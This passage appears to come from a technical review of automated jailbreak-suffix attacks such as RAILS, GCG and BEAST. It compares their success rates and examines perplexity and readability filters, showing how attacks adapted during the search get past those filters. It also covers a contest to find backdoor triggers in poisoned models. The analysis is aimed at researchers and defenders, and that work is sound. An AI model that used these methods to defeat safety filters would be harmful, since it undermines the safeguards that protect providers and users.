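Nurlanov and colleagues make this case most directly with RAILS, their random search from 2026. It needs the target's output probabilities and works as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of random tokens.
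2. Make 1,024 copies, each with a random token swap.
3. Compute the target's loss on every copy, and store each copy with its loss in a history.
4. Continue from the copy with the lowest loss, even if it is worse than the suffix it came from.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 400 to 600 rounds.
6. Choose 100 suffixes from the history. Half are the ones with the lowest loss overall, and half are the best suffixes from randomly chosen rounds.
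7. Send all 100 to the target, let a classifier judge the replies, and keep up to 20 suffixes that worked. A second classifier judges the final attempts with these.

The loss in step 3 is mostly what Nurlanov and colleagues call an auto-regressive loss. For the $k$-th token of the chosen opening $y$, after input $x$, it is

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if the greedy reply departs from } y \text{ before token } k \\ -\log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

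The search adds 0.9 times this loss to 0.1 times the ordinary target-prefix loss. The penalty of 100 deals with token shift. In the earlier example of two eight-token openings with the same average loss, the one that greedy decoding never produces now averages 79.3 per token, while the other stays at 0.58. Improving later tokens therefore barely lowers the loss until the earlier ones are right.

### An equal-budget test on Llama 2

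Nurlanov and colleagues compared RAILS with GCG on Llama-2-7B, giving each attack a 20-token suffix and about 250,000 loss evaluations. The core version of RAILS uses random swaps with the ordinary loss and submits a single suffix, as GCG does.

| Attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45 ± 5 |
| RAILS, core search only | 42 ± 4 |
| RAILS without the new loss | 77 ± 1 |
| RAILS with one final suffix instead of 20 | 78 ± 3 |
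| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2 |

The core search and GCG had results too close to tell apart, so the gradient gave no measurable advantage in this test. Earlier experiments by other teams found a moderate advantage, but they counted how often the model produced a chosen opening or string, while this test counts harmful replies.

Full RAILS scores 38 points higher than its core. The score drops by only 3 points without the new loss, and by only 2 when one final suffix is submitted instead of 20. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from selecting suffixes from the history, although no version removes only that part.

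Selecting 100 suffixes also gives the attack many more chances. If each suffix had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one would work 87% of the time. In a separate comparison, choosing the 100 suffixes by low loss alone gave a success rate of about 78% in this validation step, and mixing in suffixes from random rounds raised it to 86%. So the variety helps, but much of the gain probably comes from judging 100 replies instead of one.

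GCG also tests hundreds of suffixes at every step, and an attacker could store and judge those in the same way. Nurlanov and colleagues didn't do this for GCG. The gap between 80% and 45% is therefore evidence for selecting suffixes with a judge, but only weak evidence about where the candidate tokens should come from.

Their main comparison covers five open chat models from 2023 and 2024. It shows the best success rate that each attack achieved, in percent.

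| Target model | RAILS | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 90.2 | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.7 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 | 80.5 | 92.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 100 | 78.0 | 26.8 |

### A benchmark of ten models

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison as part of their work on fluency filters. They tested ten open models on 300 HarmBench requests, gave each model the safety instructions written for Llama 2, and scored the responses with HarmBench's own judge. The table shows success rates in percent without any filter.

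| Target model | BEAST | GCG | Random search with a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 36 | 82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 | 28 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 24 | 94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 32 | 94 |
| Starling-7B | 16 | 61 | 96 |
| Vicuna-13B | 32 | 70 | 98 |
| Average | 10 | 28 | 89 |

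BEAST had its usual settings and no time limit, so a short run can't explain its low scores.

The random search in the last column comes from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024). The search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it makes the first word of the chosen opening more probable. However, the attack also places the request inside a long handwritten template, which tells the model how to begin its reply. The researchers refined the template's rules one at a time against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

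BEAST and GCG add their suffixes to the bare request, so the 10% average is for a beam search without a template, while the 89% average is for a random search with one. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the template's effect separately on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the last column, the search also starts from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and a better start |
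|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |

The template accounted for all of the success on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It had no success by itself on the two Llama models, so the search was essential there, but these results don't show how well the search would have done without the template. The core version of RAILS reached 42% on Llama-2-7B with random swaps and no template, which partly answers that question.

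Random search had two further advantages in the ten-model benchmark. Boreiko and colleagues started it from a ready-made suffix, which they note hides some of the resources the attack needs. They also let the judge check up to ten suffixes from different points in each run, but describe no such allowance for BEAST.

A template seems to help a beam search too. Adversarial decoding reached 73.5% on Llama-3.1-8B with a handwritten template and HarmBench's judge, while BEAST reached 5% in the ten-model benchmark. In each case, Llama-3.1-8B was both the proposer and the target. The two experiments used different requests and prompts, so the template may not explain the entire difference. Still, the 89% should not be attributed to random tokens alone.

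### Why BEAST scores 89% in one paper and 12.2% in another

Sadasivan and colleagues report that BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B in one minute. Nurlanov and colleagues list a 12.2% success rate for the same attack and model. The table compares the experiments and includes the ten-model benchmark for reference.

| | BEAST's own paper | Ten-model benchmark | RAILS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
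| Vicuna-7B | 89% | Not tested | 12.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% | 32% | Not tested |
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Requests | First 100 in AdvBench | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench, apparently 41 |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | HarmBench's classifier | A trained classifier |
| Replies per prompt | Five, any may succeed | One | Not stated for BEAST |
| System prompt | Vicuna's usual one | Llama 2's safety prompt | Not stated |

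The number of replies could make the largest difference. If every request to Vicuna-13B were equally easy and every reply independent, a success rate of 82% with five replies would imply 29% with one, close to the 32% in the ten-model benchmark. Real requests vary in difficulty, which would make the single-reply rate higher than 29%, so the stricter judge, the different requests and the safety prompt probably contribute to the difference too.

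For Vicuna-7B, the equivalent single-reply rate is 36%, still far above 12.2%. Human raters mostly agreed with the refusal-phrase judge on this model, so the judge is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. The small sample can't explain it either, because 5 successes in 41 requests is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 26%.

BEAST reached 92.6% on Qwen-7B, which makes its 12.2% on Vicuna even stranger. A strict judge, harder requests or fewer replies should have lowered the Qwen result too, so something specific to Vicuna, such as its system prompt or chat template, may have held BEAST back. Vicuna-7B complied with 7% of AdvBench requests without any attack, so a rate of 12.2% would mean that BEAST hardly worked.

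It's also unclear where the 12.2% comes from. Nurlanov and colleagues credit their baseline figures to HarmBench and the ten-model benchmark. But Boreiko and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, not Vicuna-7B, and their BEAST figures for the Llama models don't match those in the RAILS paper. HarmBench's comparison doesn't seem to include BEAST. All five BEAST figures correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 41 requests, so Nurlanov and colleagues probably ran the attack themselves.

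Some of their other baseline figures do match those in the ten-model benchmark, which used 300 requests, so narrow wins in their table are unreliable. For example, they list template-based random search at 82.0% on Llama-2-7B and RAILS at 90.2%. If RAILS succeeded on 37 of 41 requests, its true rate could be from about 77% to 96%.

### An equal-compute test without templates

*Claudini* (2026) compared attacks without the template and with equal computing budgets. It used AI agents to invent new attack algorithms and compared them with 33 published ones, including BEAST, RAILS and the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. In a harmless task, each attack had to make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens, with only a 15-token suffix in the prompt. The budget allowed very roughly 285,000 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model, and BEAST could use its share to repeat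 its search many times.

GCG reached an average loss of 4.43 across five open models, compared with 12.33 for the random search, 13.01 for RAILS and 13.58 for BEAST (lower is better). RAILS ran with the ordinary loss, and the random search ran without its template or ready-made suffix.

BEAST came last of the three gradient-free attacks, but none made much progress. On Llama-2-7B, BEAST finished with a loss of 11.3, RAILS with 11.1 and the random search with 9.8. The size of these losses suggests that they are averages per token. If so, a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.4. All three attacks finished close to that, so the small differences between them mean little.

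Random target tokens also remove the main reason to use a proposer. Ordinary wording might lead a model towards an ordinary reply, such as one that begins with "Bonjour", but it has no particular connection to ten unrelated tokens. *Claudini* warns that an attack can rank low on this task without being weak in the setting it was designed for.

The test counts against gradient-free search in general. GCG's large lead conflicts with its tie against the core version of RAILS on harmful requests. One likely reason is that a model can produce an agreeable opening fairly easily, so random search can find a suitable suffix by luck. Getting the model to produce ten random tokens takes a much more precise suffix, and the gradient helps a lot in finding one.

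### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons tests a separate proposer. BEAST takes its tokens from the target model and searches left to right, while RAILS can replace any token in any round. BEAST's low scores could come from its proposals, its search or both.

As in the test of gradients proposed earlier, only the source of the candidate tokens should change. The simplest version would alter one step of BEAST. For each partial suffix, it would draw the 15 next tokens from one of four sources:

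- the whole vocabulary, with equal probability;
- the whole vocabulary, in proportion to how common each token is in ordinary text;
- the target's own predictions;
- the predictions of a separate model without safety training.

Everything else would stay the same, including the loss, the computing budget, the suffix length and the judge. The second source matters because a language model might help only by avoiding rare tokens, which a table of word frequencies could also do. Running the same four sources inside a search that swaps tokens, such as RAILS, would show whether the weakness is the left-to-right order.

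The experiment would also need more requests than the RAILS comparison had. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between success rates near 50% would take about 390 requests per source if the groups were independent. Using the same requests for every source would reduce that number.

No such comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although several studies contain parts of one. The gradient-prediction experiment by Ciosek and colleagues has the right design but no language-model proposer. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) uses a deliberately simple random search that tries a batch of random tokens at each position in order. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares GCG with random suffixes of the same length. That control is weak because it replaces all ten tokens in every round and so never builds on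 a good suffix.

Boreiko and colleagues came close to testing a very crude proposer. They limited the template-based random search to the 100,000 most common pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text, so that its suffixes could pass their fluency filter. A table of common pairs is about the simplest possible language model. Average attack success fell from 89% to 82%. It fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B and barely changed on Llama-3.1-8B. More natural proposals therefore didn't improve the attack, but the filter may have caused part of the drop, since every suffix also had to pass it.

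A contest to find hidden triggers suggests the opposite. The organisers had poisoned the training of five Llama-2-7B models so that a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens would switch off each model's refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered random search over the full vocabulary too inefficient. Since all five models came from the same base model, they looked for tokens whose internal representations differed unusually widely between models. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Random search over these short lists won the contest, with limited use of gradients on some models.

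A good shortlist can therefore make a hard search practical, and a proposer is meant to supply one. In the contest, though, the shortlist came from specific evidence about the hidden strings. The probability a language model assigns to a token is much weaker evidence that the token will work.

### What random search needs

Random search usually has to score many more candidates than an attack that uses a proposer. A full RAILS run tests between about 410,000 and 614,000 suffixes, while a full BEAST run tests 8,775. The comparison between them therefore reflects the much larger number of candidates RAILS tests as well as its different source of tokens. Nurlanov and colleagues acknowledge that RAILS requires a lot of computation.

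The difference can be much smaller on an easy target. RAILS took an average of 12 rounds (about 12,000 candidates) to find its first working suffix for Vicuna-7B, and 173 rounds (about 177,000 candidates) for Llama-2-7B. A template and a ready-made suffix also shorten the search. When Boreiko and colleagues tested template-based search on 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the median run used only as much compute as a few thousand forward passes, not counting the work that went into the template and starting suffix.

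Random search also depends on output probabilities. A single random change rarely turns a refusal into an answer, so the search keeps changes that make the chosen opening slightly more likely. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models, the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step were enough, because they could usually word the prompt so that the wanted token was among them. But GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for identical queries, even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, so the search sometimes kept changes that hadn't helped.

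The researchers had to use other methods against Claude models because Anthropic's service did not provide probabilities. BEAST, which uses a proposer, would have failed there for the same reason. Other attacks with a proposer, such as LIAR and GASP, have an advantage here because they can work without probabilities, since a whole fluent suffix has a reasonable chance of changing the reply by itself.

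The suffixes from random search are also mostly gibberish, which makes them easier to notice, though some have meaning for the target. Nurlanov and colleagues started from random tokens and found fragments of familiar attack strategies in the finished suffixes, including role-play and formatting instructions. The search had selected those fragments using the loss, without any language model to suggest them.

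## Does a fluent proposer make an attack harder to detect?

A fluent proposer makes an attack harder to catch with a filter that looks for improbable text. It helps less against a check on whether the text makes sense. An attacker can also get past a filter by adapting a search that uses no proposer.

### How a perplexity filter works

The simplest detector runs each incoming prompt through a language model and blocks it if its perplexity is above a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to propose this. The defender can set the threshold from the perplexity of ordinary prompts, so the filter needs no examples of attacks.

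Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 80% of the attacks and blocks 1% of the harmless prompts. The filter then blocks 80 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts, so more than 99% of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

A filter that averages over the whole prompt can also miss a short suffix. If 100 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 56. Some filters therefore slide a short window along the text and block the prompt if any window is too improbable.

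### Why a model finds its own text predictable

The defender may measure perplexity with a different model from the one that proposed the tokens. If $P$ is the proposer and $Q$ is the defender's model, then for text $x$ drawn from $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log P(x)] + \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The divergence is never negative, so on average the proposer's text is at least as predictable under the proposer as under any other model. If the divergence is 1 nat per token, perplexity is typically about 2.7 times as high under the defender's model. Measuring perplexity with the proposer, or with a closely related model, is therefore likely to make the attack look harder to detect than it is.

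An attacker can guarantee a low perplexity under the proposer by rejecting every token with a probability below some minimum $p$. No token then has a negative log-probability above $-\log p$, so the average can't exceed that either:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right) \le \exp(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}$$

If the proposer assigns every chosen token a probability of at least 0.02, the text's perplexity is at most 50. This bound holds only when perplexity is measured with the same proposer and the same context as in the search. In adversarial decoding, that context includes a short instruction that the defender never sees. A brand name may be likely after an instruction to mention the brand often, but much less likely without it.

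### Why taking the likeliest tokens is not enough

BEAST, adversarial decoding and LIAR set no such minimum on a token's probability. Adversarial decoding considers the ten most likely tokens and LIAR the 50 most likely, which limits the number of choices but not how improbable each can be. After "the United States of", for example, "America" might have nearly all the probability, and the tenth most likely token might have a probability of one in a million.

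Choosing among the candidates by attack loss makes this worse, even if the loss is unrelated to how likely a token is. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.82 and nine others have 0.02 each. Ordinary sampling picks the likely token most of the time, and the resulting text has a perplexity of about 2.4. If all ten tokens are equally likely to have the lowest attack loss, the search picks an improbable one nine times out of ten, and perplexity rises to about 34.

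BEAST makes this kind of choice after every token, so the effect builds up along the suffix. Sadasivan and colleagues control the trade-off between success and readability with one setting, $k$. It sets both the beam size and the number of tokens tried for each partial suffix. Cutting $k$ from 15 to 3 reduced the time per request on Vicuna-7B to ten seconds, but lowered the success rate from 98% to 66%.

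LIAR chooses only between complete suffixes, which limits how much selection can raise perplexity. If one in 10,000 of GPT-2's suffixes exceeds a perplexity threshold, the chance that any of 100 samples exceeds it is at most 1%, so the best of the 100 exceeds it at most 1% of the time.

### The reported perplexities

Paulus and colleagues used the base version of Llama-2-7B to measure each suffix's perplexity given the request before it. The table shows the average for suffixes made to attack each target model. The GCG and AutoDAN results are for the versions that find one suffix for all requests.

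| Target model | AdvPrompter | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 7.1 | 17.1 | 99,782 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.0 | 13.1 | 89,474 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.0 | 76.3 | 91,473 |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.9 | 79.0 | 104,750 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 | 57.4 | 114,190 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 373.7 | 106,375 |

A model that gave every token in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. GCG's suffixes have about three times that perplexity, so almost any perplexity filter that examines the suffix closely should detect them.

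The perplexity comparison favours AdvPrompter because its proposer and fluency penalty are both based on the model used to measure perplexity. A different model would probably give AdvPrompter's suffixes a higher perplexity. That could narrow its lead over AutoDAN, but it can't plausibly close the gap with GCG, whose suffixes have more than 7,000 times the perplexity of AdvPrompter's on Vicuna-7B.

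AdvPrompter's suffixes were least fluent against Llama-2-7B, the target that was hardest to attack. A warm start made the attack on this model more successful but also raised the suffixes' perplexity from 86.8 to 158.8. The low perplexities for Vicuna, Falcon and Pythia therefore come from targets that could be attacked without unusual wording.

Beetham and colleagues report an average perplexity of 2.13 for LIAR over six targets, compared with 28.93 for AdvPrompter. The AdvPrompter figure is the average of the column above, so it was computed with base Llama-2-7B. For LIAR, the formula uses the same symbol for the measuring model and the target, so it is unclear whether perplexity was computed with the target, Llama 2 or GPT-2.

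The perplexity of 2.13 is surprisingly low, whichever model was used to calculate it. GPT-2's samples should be most predictable under GPT-2's own sampling distribution, so each token must have been about as predictable, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens. That is unusual for a small model sampling freely from its 50 most likely tokens. Very repetitive suffixes or a difference in the calculation could explain the figure.

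Beetham and colleagues present this comparison as a direct test of robustness to perplexity-based defences, but it doesn't apply a filter. A filter accepts or rejects each prompt separately, so an average doesn't show how many prompts would pass or whether those prompts are the ones that succeed as attacks.

### BEAST under a filter

Sadasivan and colleagues tested their attack against a perplexity filter. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified AdvBench request, so the filter blocked none of them. The table shows success rates on Vicuna-7B in percent. PAIR is an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the whole prompt.

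| Attack | One minute | With filter | Two minutes | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 89 | 70 | 96 | 70 |
| PAIR | 46 | 40 | 56 | 46 |
| AutoDAN | 20 | 14 | 32 | 20 |

BEAST remained the most successful attack with the filter on, but it lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of its successes. Running it for a second minute raised its success rate by seven points without the filter but did not raise it with the filter. The extra successes probably came from less natural suffixes, as expected from the trade-off in $k$.

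The threshold may be stricter than a real service could use. AdvBench requests are short, tidy English sentences, whereas real users also paste in code, tables and misspelt text. A threshold high enough to let all of that through would block fewer BEAST suffixes. The BEAST search also included no step to avoid the filter. Dropping candidates above the threshold during the search might have recovered some of the loss.

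### Text that is predictable but makes no sense

Zhang and colleagues argue that low perplexity is not enough to avoid detection, because a defender can ask a language model whether the text is readable. Their filter has GPT-4o rate each text from 0 to 5 and blocks those with low ratings. They compared it with a perplexity filter that uses the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

To make the comparison fair, they adjusted both filters to catch 80% of the attack texts and then counted how many ordinary texts each one blocked. For the direct attacks on chat models, the ordinary texts were user prompts from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions; for the attacks on search systems, they were passages from MS MARCO.

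| Attack texts | Written by | Ordinary texts blocked by perplexity filter | Ordinary texts blocked by readability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for chat models | BEAST | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Prompts for chat models | Adversarial decoding | 99.0% | 25.0% |
| Documents for retrieval | BEAST | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Documents for retrieval | Adversarial decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

For chat prompts, the perplexity filter was useless at this setting, because it would have to block nearly every ordinary user to catch 80% of the BEAST prompts. This is consistent with the earlier test, in which a much more lenient filter removed about a fifth of BEAST's successes, since the fifth of prompts with the highest perplexity is far easier to catch than four fifths of them.

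The 99% figure may partly reflect the template Zhang and colleagues put around the request. Their example template states the task once in the opening that the model should use and again as a question. The second copy of a phrase is very easy for a language model to predict. If 15 tokens have a perplexity of 30 and the same tokens then repeat with an average negative log-probability of 0.1, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 6. If the filter scored the template along with the suffix, repetition alone could have made the attacks look more ordinary than the Alpaca prompts. Running the filter on the template without a suffix would test this, as would using a filter with a short window.

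The readability filter did much better against BEAST, and adversarial decoding was built to defeat it. That attack rewards text that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rates as readable, and the effect carried over to GPT-4o, which the attacker never queried. The filter's false alarms rose from 5% to 25% for chat prompts and from 0% to 63.3% for retrieval documents. An attacker can therefore prepare for the defender's judge without access to it.

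This readability does not seem to weaken the attack much. When Zhang and colleagues ran BEAST themselves on the same chat models, adversarial decoding was 9 percentage points ahead of it on Llama-3.1-8B and 3 points behind on Qwen-2.5-7B.

For retrieval, the better filter depends on the attack. The readability filter was better against BEAST. Against adversarial decoding, the perplexity filter was better, blocking 16.7% of ordinary passages compared with 63.3% for the readability filter. This is possibly because documents packed with a brand name can be grammatical but oddly worded, so a perplexity filter would flag them when a judge that scores only readability would not.

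These percentages come from small samples. The retrieval figures all correspond to whole numbers out of 30, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues tested about 30 ordinary passages. If so, 13.3% and 16.7% differ by one passage, and 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. But the gap between 0% and 63.3% is too large to be due to chance.

A readability judge is also more expensive than a perplexity filter, particularly if it is a large commercial model that has to read every document in a collection. Even the 5% false-positive rate for BEAST would mean rejecting one harmless prompt in 20.

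### A filter built from pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues wanted a filter that doesn't depend on any particular language model, so that they could compare attacks on different targets under the same rule. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. The probability of a token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is roughly the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times $w_{n-1}$ occurs. They added one to every count so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero.

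The filter calculates perplexity in a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs:

$$\text{PPL}_2 = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The filter slides the window along the prompt and blocks the prompt if any window scores 38,276 or higher. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass. About 99.9% of complete prompts in a cleaned version of Alpaca also pass.

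The threshold is lenient. Suppose a window contains two pairs that never occur in the collection, each beginning with a token that occurs a billion times, so that each pair has a probability of about one in a billion. The window still passes if the other five pairs have a geometric mean probability above about one in 650. A suffix can therefore contain a lot of nonsense, as long as it isn't too concentrated.

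The researchers also counted longer sequences, of up to six tokens, but these separated attacks from ordinary text less well. Most long sequences never occur even in a very large collection of text, so ordinary sentences look suspicious too. The filter worked best with a window of eight tokens, compared with 2, 4 and 16, and at that size it caught all 95 GCG suffixes in their test set.

### What it costs an attack to adapt

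Boreiko and colleagues first ran five attacks unchanged and applied the filter afterwards. They then changed each attack so that it avoided blocked text during the search:

- GCG kept only token swaps that passed the filter when it made its shortlist.
- The random search with a template used only common pairs of tokens and accepted a change only if the prompt passed.
- BEAST drew new tokens when its candidates failed, and gave up if none passed after a fixed number of tries.
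- PAIR and an evolutionary attack that starts from human-written prompts discarded rewritten prompts that failed.

The table shows average success rates in percent over the ten models in their benchmark.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| Evolutionary attack | 22 | 16 | 19 |
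| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The published average for unchanged GCG is 9%, but the ten results it is based on average 0.9%, so the 9% looks like a decimal-point error.

The middle column shows the advantage of a fluent proposer. BEAST worked almost as well with the filter, while the two attacks that produce gibberish stopped working almost completely. Anyone who tested only unchanged attacks would conclude that the filter is a sufficient defense against those two.

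Adaptation removes most of that advantage. Under the filter, GCG's success rate recovered to 24% and the random search's to 82%, so both remained ahead of BEAST, which passes the filter easily. The random search benefits from its template, but GCG doesn't have that help and still succeeds more than twice as often as BEAST. A fluent proposer is therefore convenient for passing this filter, but unnecessary for an attacker who can check candidates during the search.

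The adapted suffixes were only as natural as the filter required, which was far from fluent. Against Llama-2-7B, the random search's median perplexity under the pair filter fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. In eight-token windows, the same suffixes' median perplexity under Llama-2-7B fell from 784,487 to 56,338, still higher than random guessing from the vocabulary would give.

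A filter that uses the target model's own perplexity doesn't stop the attack. Boreiko and colleagues tested the random search on 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, with the filter's thresholds set to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts.

| Filter | Success rate | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Pairs of tokens | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B's perplexity in a window | 62% | 6.8 |

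The prompts that passed the windowed version also passed a filter that measured Llama-2-7B's perplexity over the whole prompt. Boreiko and colleagues argue that model-based filters create a false sense of security, because they increase the computation needed to find attacks without making them less successful. The warning is fair for researchers, who may run out of computing time and conclude that a defence works. Making an attacker use seven times as much computation still gives a defender some protection, though an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to use it.

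### Stricter thresholds and other languages

A stricter filter does reduce success rates. When Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary text would pass instead of 99.9%, the adapted random search succeeded roughly 25% of the time at most on Llama-2-7B. The filter may block more than 5% of users' ordinary prompts, however, because they calibrated the threshold on eight-token windows. A 30-token prompt contains 23 of these windows, and any one of them can get the whole prompt blocked.

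The filter also blocks some languages much more often than others. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests from HarmBench and counted how many the 99.9% filter blocked. These requests are harmful, but the filter measures only how unusual the wording is, so the results show how it would treat ordinary prompts in those languages.

| Language | Blocked |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Korean | 0% |
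| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |

Boreiko and colleagues consider the filter's average performance across languages good, but a service that blocked more than a quarter of its German prompts would be unusable in Germany. The filter's pair counts come from a text collection that is officially English only, and Llama 2's tokenizer cuts many European words into unusual fragments. Prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean may pass the filter because the tokenizer often splits them into single characters or parts of characters, which form more predictable pairs. A multilingual service would need to count pairs in every language it supports and check the error rate for each.

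### How gibberish from random search got through

Nurlanov and colleagues also tested their random search, RAILS, under a perplexity filter. They set the filter's threshold to block 5% of the real prompts in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. With this filter, they report success rates on Llama-2-7B of 38% for RAILS, 14% for GCG and 0% for BEAST.

In the same paper, BEAST failed on every request to Llama-2-7B even without a filter. The filter therefore had no successes to remove, and BEAST's 0% doesn't measure how easily it is detected. Comparing how easily the two attacks get past a filter requires a target on which both work, such as Qwen-7B.

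The comparison with GCG is more informative, but the difference may reflect the number of attempts. With the filter, RAILS's success rate was about 42% of its best rate without one, and GCG's was about 32%. RAILS normally submits up to 20 suffixes per request. If it did so here, each suffix would need only a 2.7% chance of passing for at least one of the 20 to pass 42% of the time. RAILS could therefore keep more of its successes than GCG even if its suffixes were no more natural.

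It is odd that GCG succeeded at all, because the pair filter blocks far fewer ordinary prompts and still reduced unchanged GCG to 0% on the same target. Nurlanov and colleagues don't name the model that measured perplexity, so the two thresholds are hard to compare. If their filter averages perplexity over the whole prompt, that would explain part of the difference, because the ordinary words of the request would lower the average. The variety of ShareGPT prompts could explain more, since strange but genuine prompts raise the threshold.

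### What defenders can conclude

A perplexity filter with a short window is a useful first check that takes little compute. It stops published gibberish attacks that nobody has adapted to evade it, at an error rate that could be acceptable for an English-language service. A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt is a poor substitute because an attacker can lower the average by adding ordinary text.

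However, the success rate of unchanged attacks under a filter is a poor estimate of security. The random search's success rate rose from 0% to 82% once it took the filter into account. Defenders should test a filter with attacks that check every candidate against it, and assume that attackers can get past it by using their own substitute for the filter. Adversarial decoding got past GPT-4o this way, using a much smaller open model.

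A service has to measure a filter's error rate on its own traffic. The tests above set their thresholds on AdvBench requests, Alpaca instructions, general text and ShareGPT conversations, which differ so much that a filter can look excellent on one collection and useless on another. Code, short messages and languages other than English need separate checks.

Combining the filters might help, because they fail on different texts. The perplexity filter was better against readable documents that repeat a brand name, and the readability judge was better against BEAST. But a service that blocks every text flagged by either filter would also produce most of the two filters' combined false alarms. In the comparison, if each filter were set to catch 80% of the documents from adversarial decoding, the combination would block at least 63.3% of ordinary passages. Sending flagged texts to a slower check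 would be more practical than blocking them.

Other defences don't depend on how natural the text is. When Beetham and colleagues added an instruction reminding the target to respond safely, LIAR's success rate with 100 attempts fell from 97.1% to 59.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 79.8% to 32.7% on Vicuna-13B. The reminder adds only a few tokens to each prompt, but the experiment doesn't show how often it made the models refuse harmless requests. Classifiers for harmful intent are another option, though attackers can also search for prompts that evade them.

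The pattern of requests may also reveal an attack that the text doesn't. LIAR sends the same request up to 100 times with different endings, each of which can look ordinary by itself. A service that compares recent prompts from the same account could notice the repetition without measuring perplexity. But it wouldn't catch a search that the attacker runs entirely on another model before sending one finished prompt.

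## Do the resulting prompts work on other models?

An attacker can avoid most of the queries that a provider might notice by running the search on an open model and sending the target only finished prompts. This works only if the prompts transfer, and papers use that word for three different things:

- Request transfer: a suffix works on new requests to the same model.
- Prompt transfer: a finished prompt works on a model that played no part in the search.
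- Proposer transfer: a language model trained to attack one target writes new prompts that work on another.

Success at one kind of transfer doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a suffix could work on nearly every request to Vicuna and on none to GPT-4. PAL and GCQ, the attacks guided by a proxy model, don't depend on any of the three kinds of transfer because they query the target throughout the search.

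### One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix works on many requests. BEAST can build one by searching on ten requests at once. For each partial suffix, the model predicts the next token ten times, once after each request. The attack adds the ten sets of logits, applies softmax, and draws the next tokens from the result. It then scores each candidate by the sum of its ten losses.

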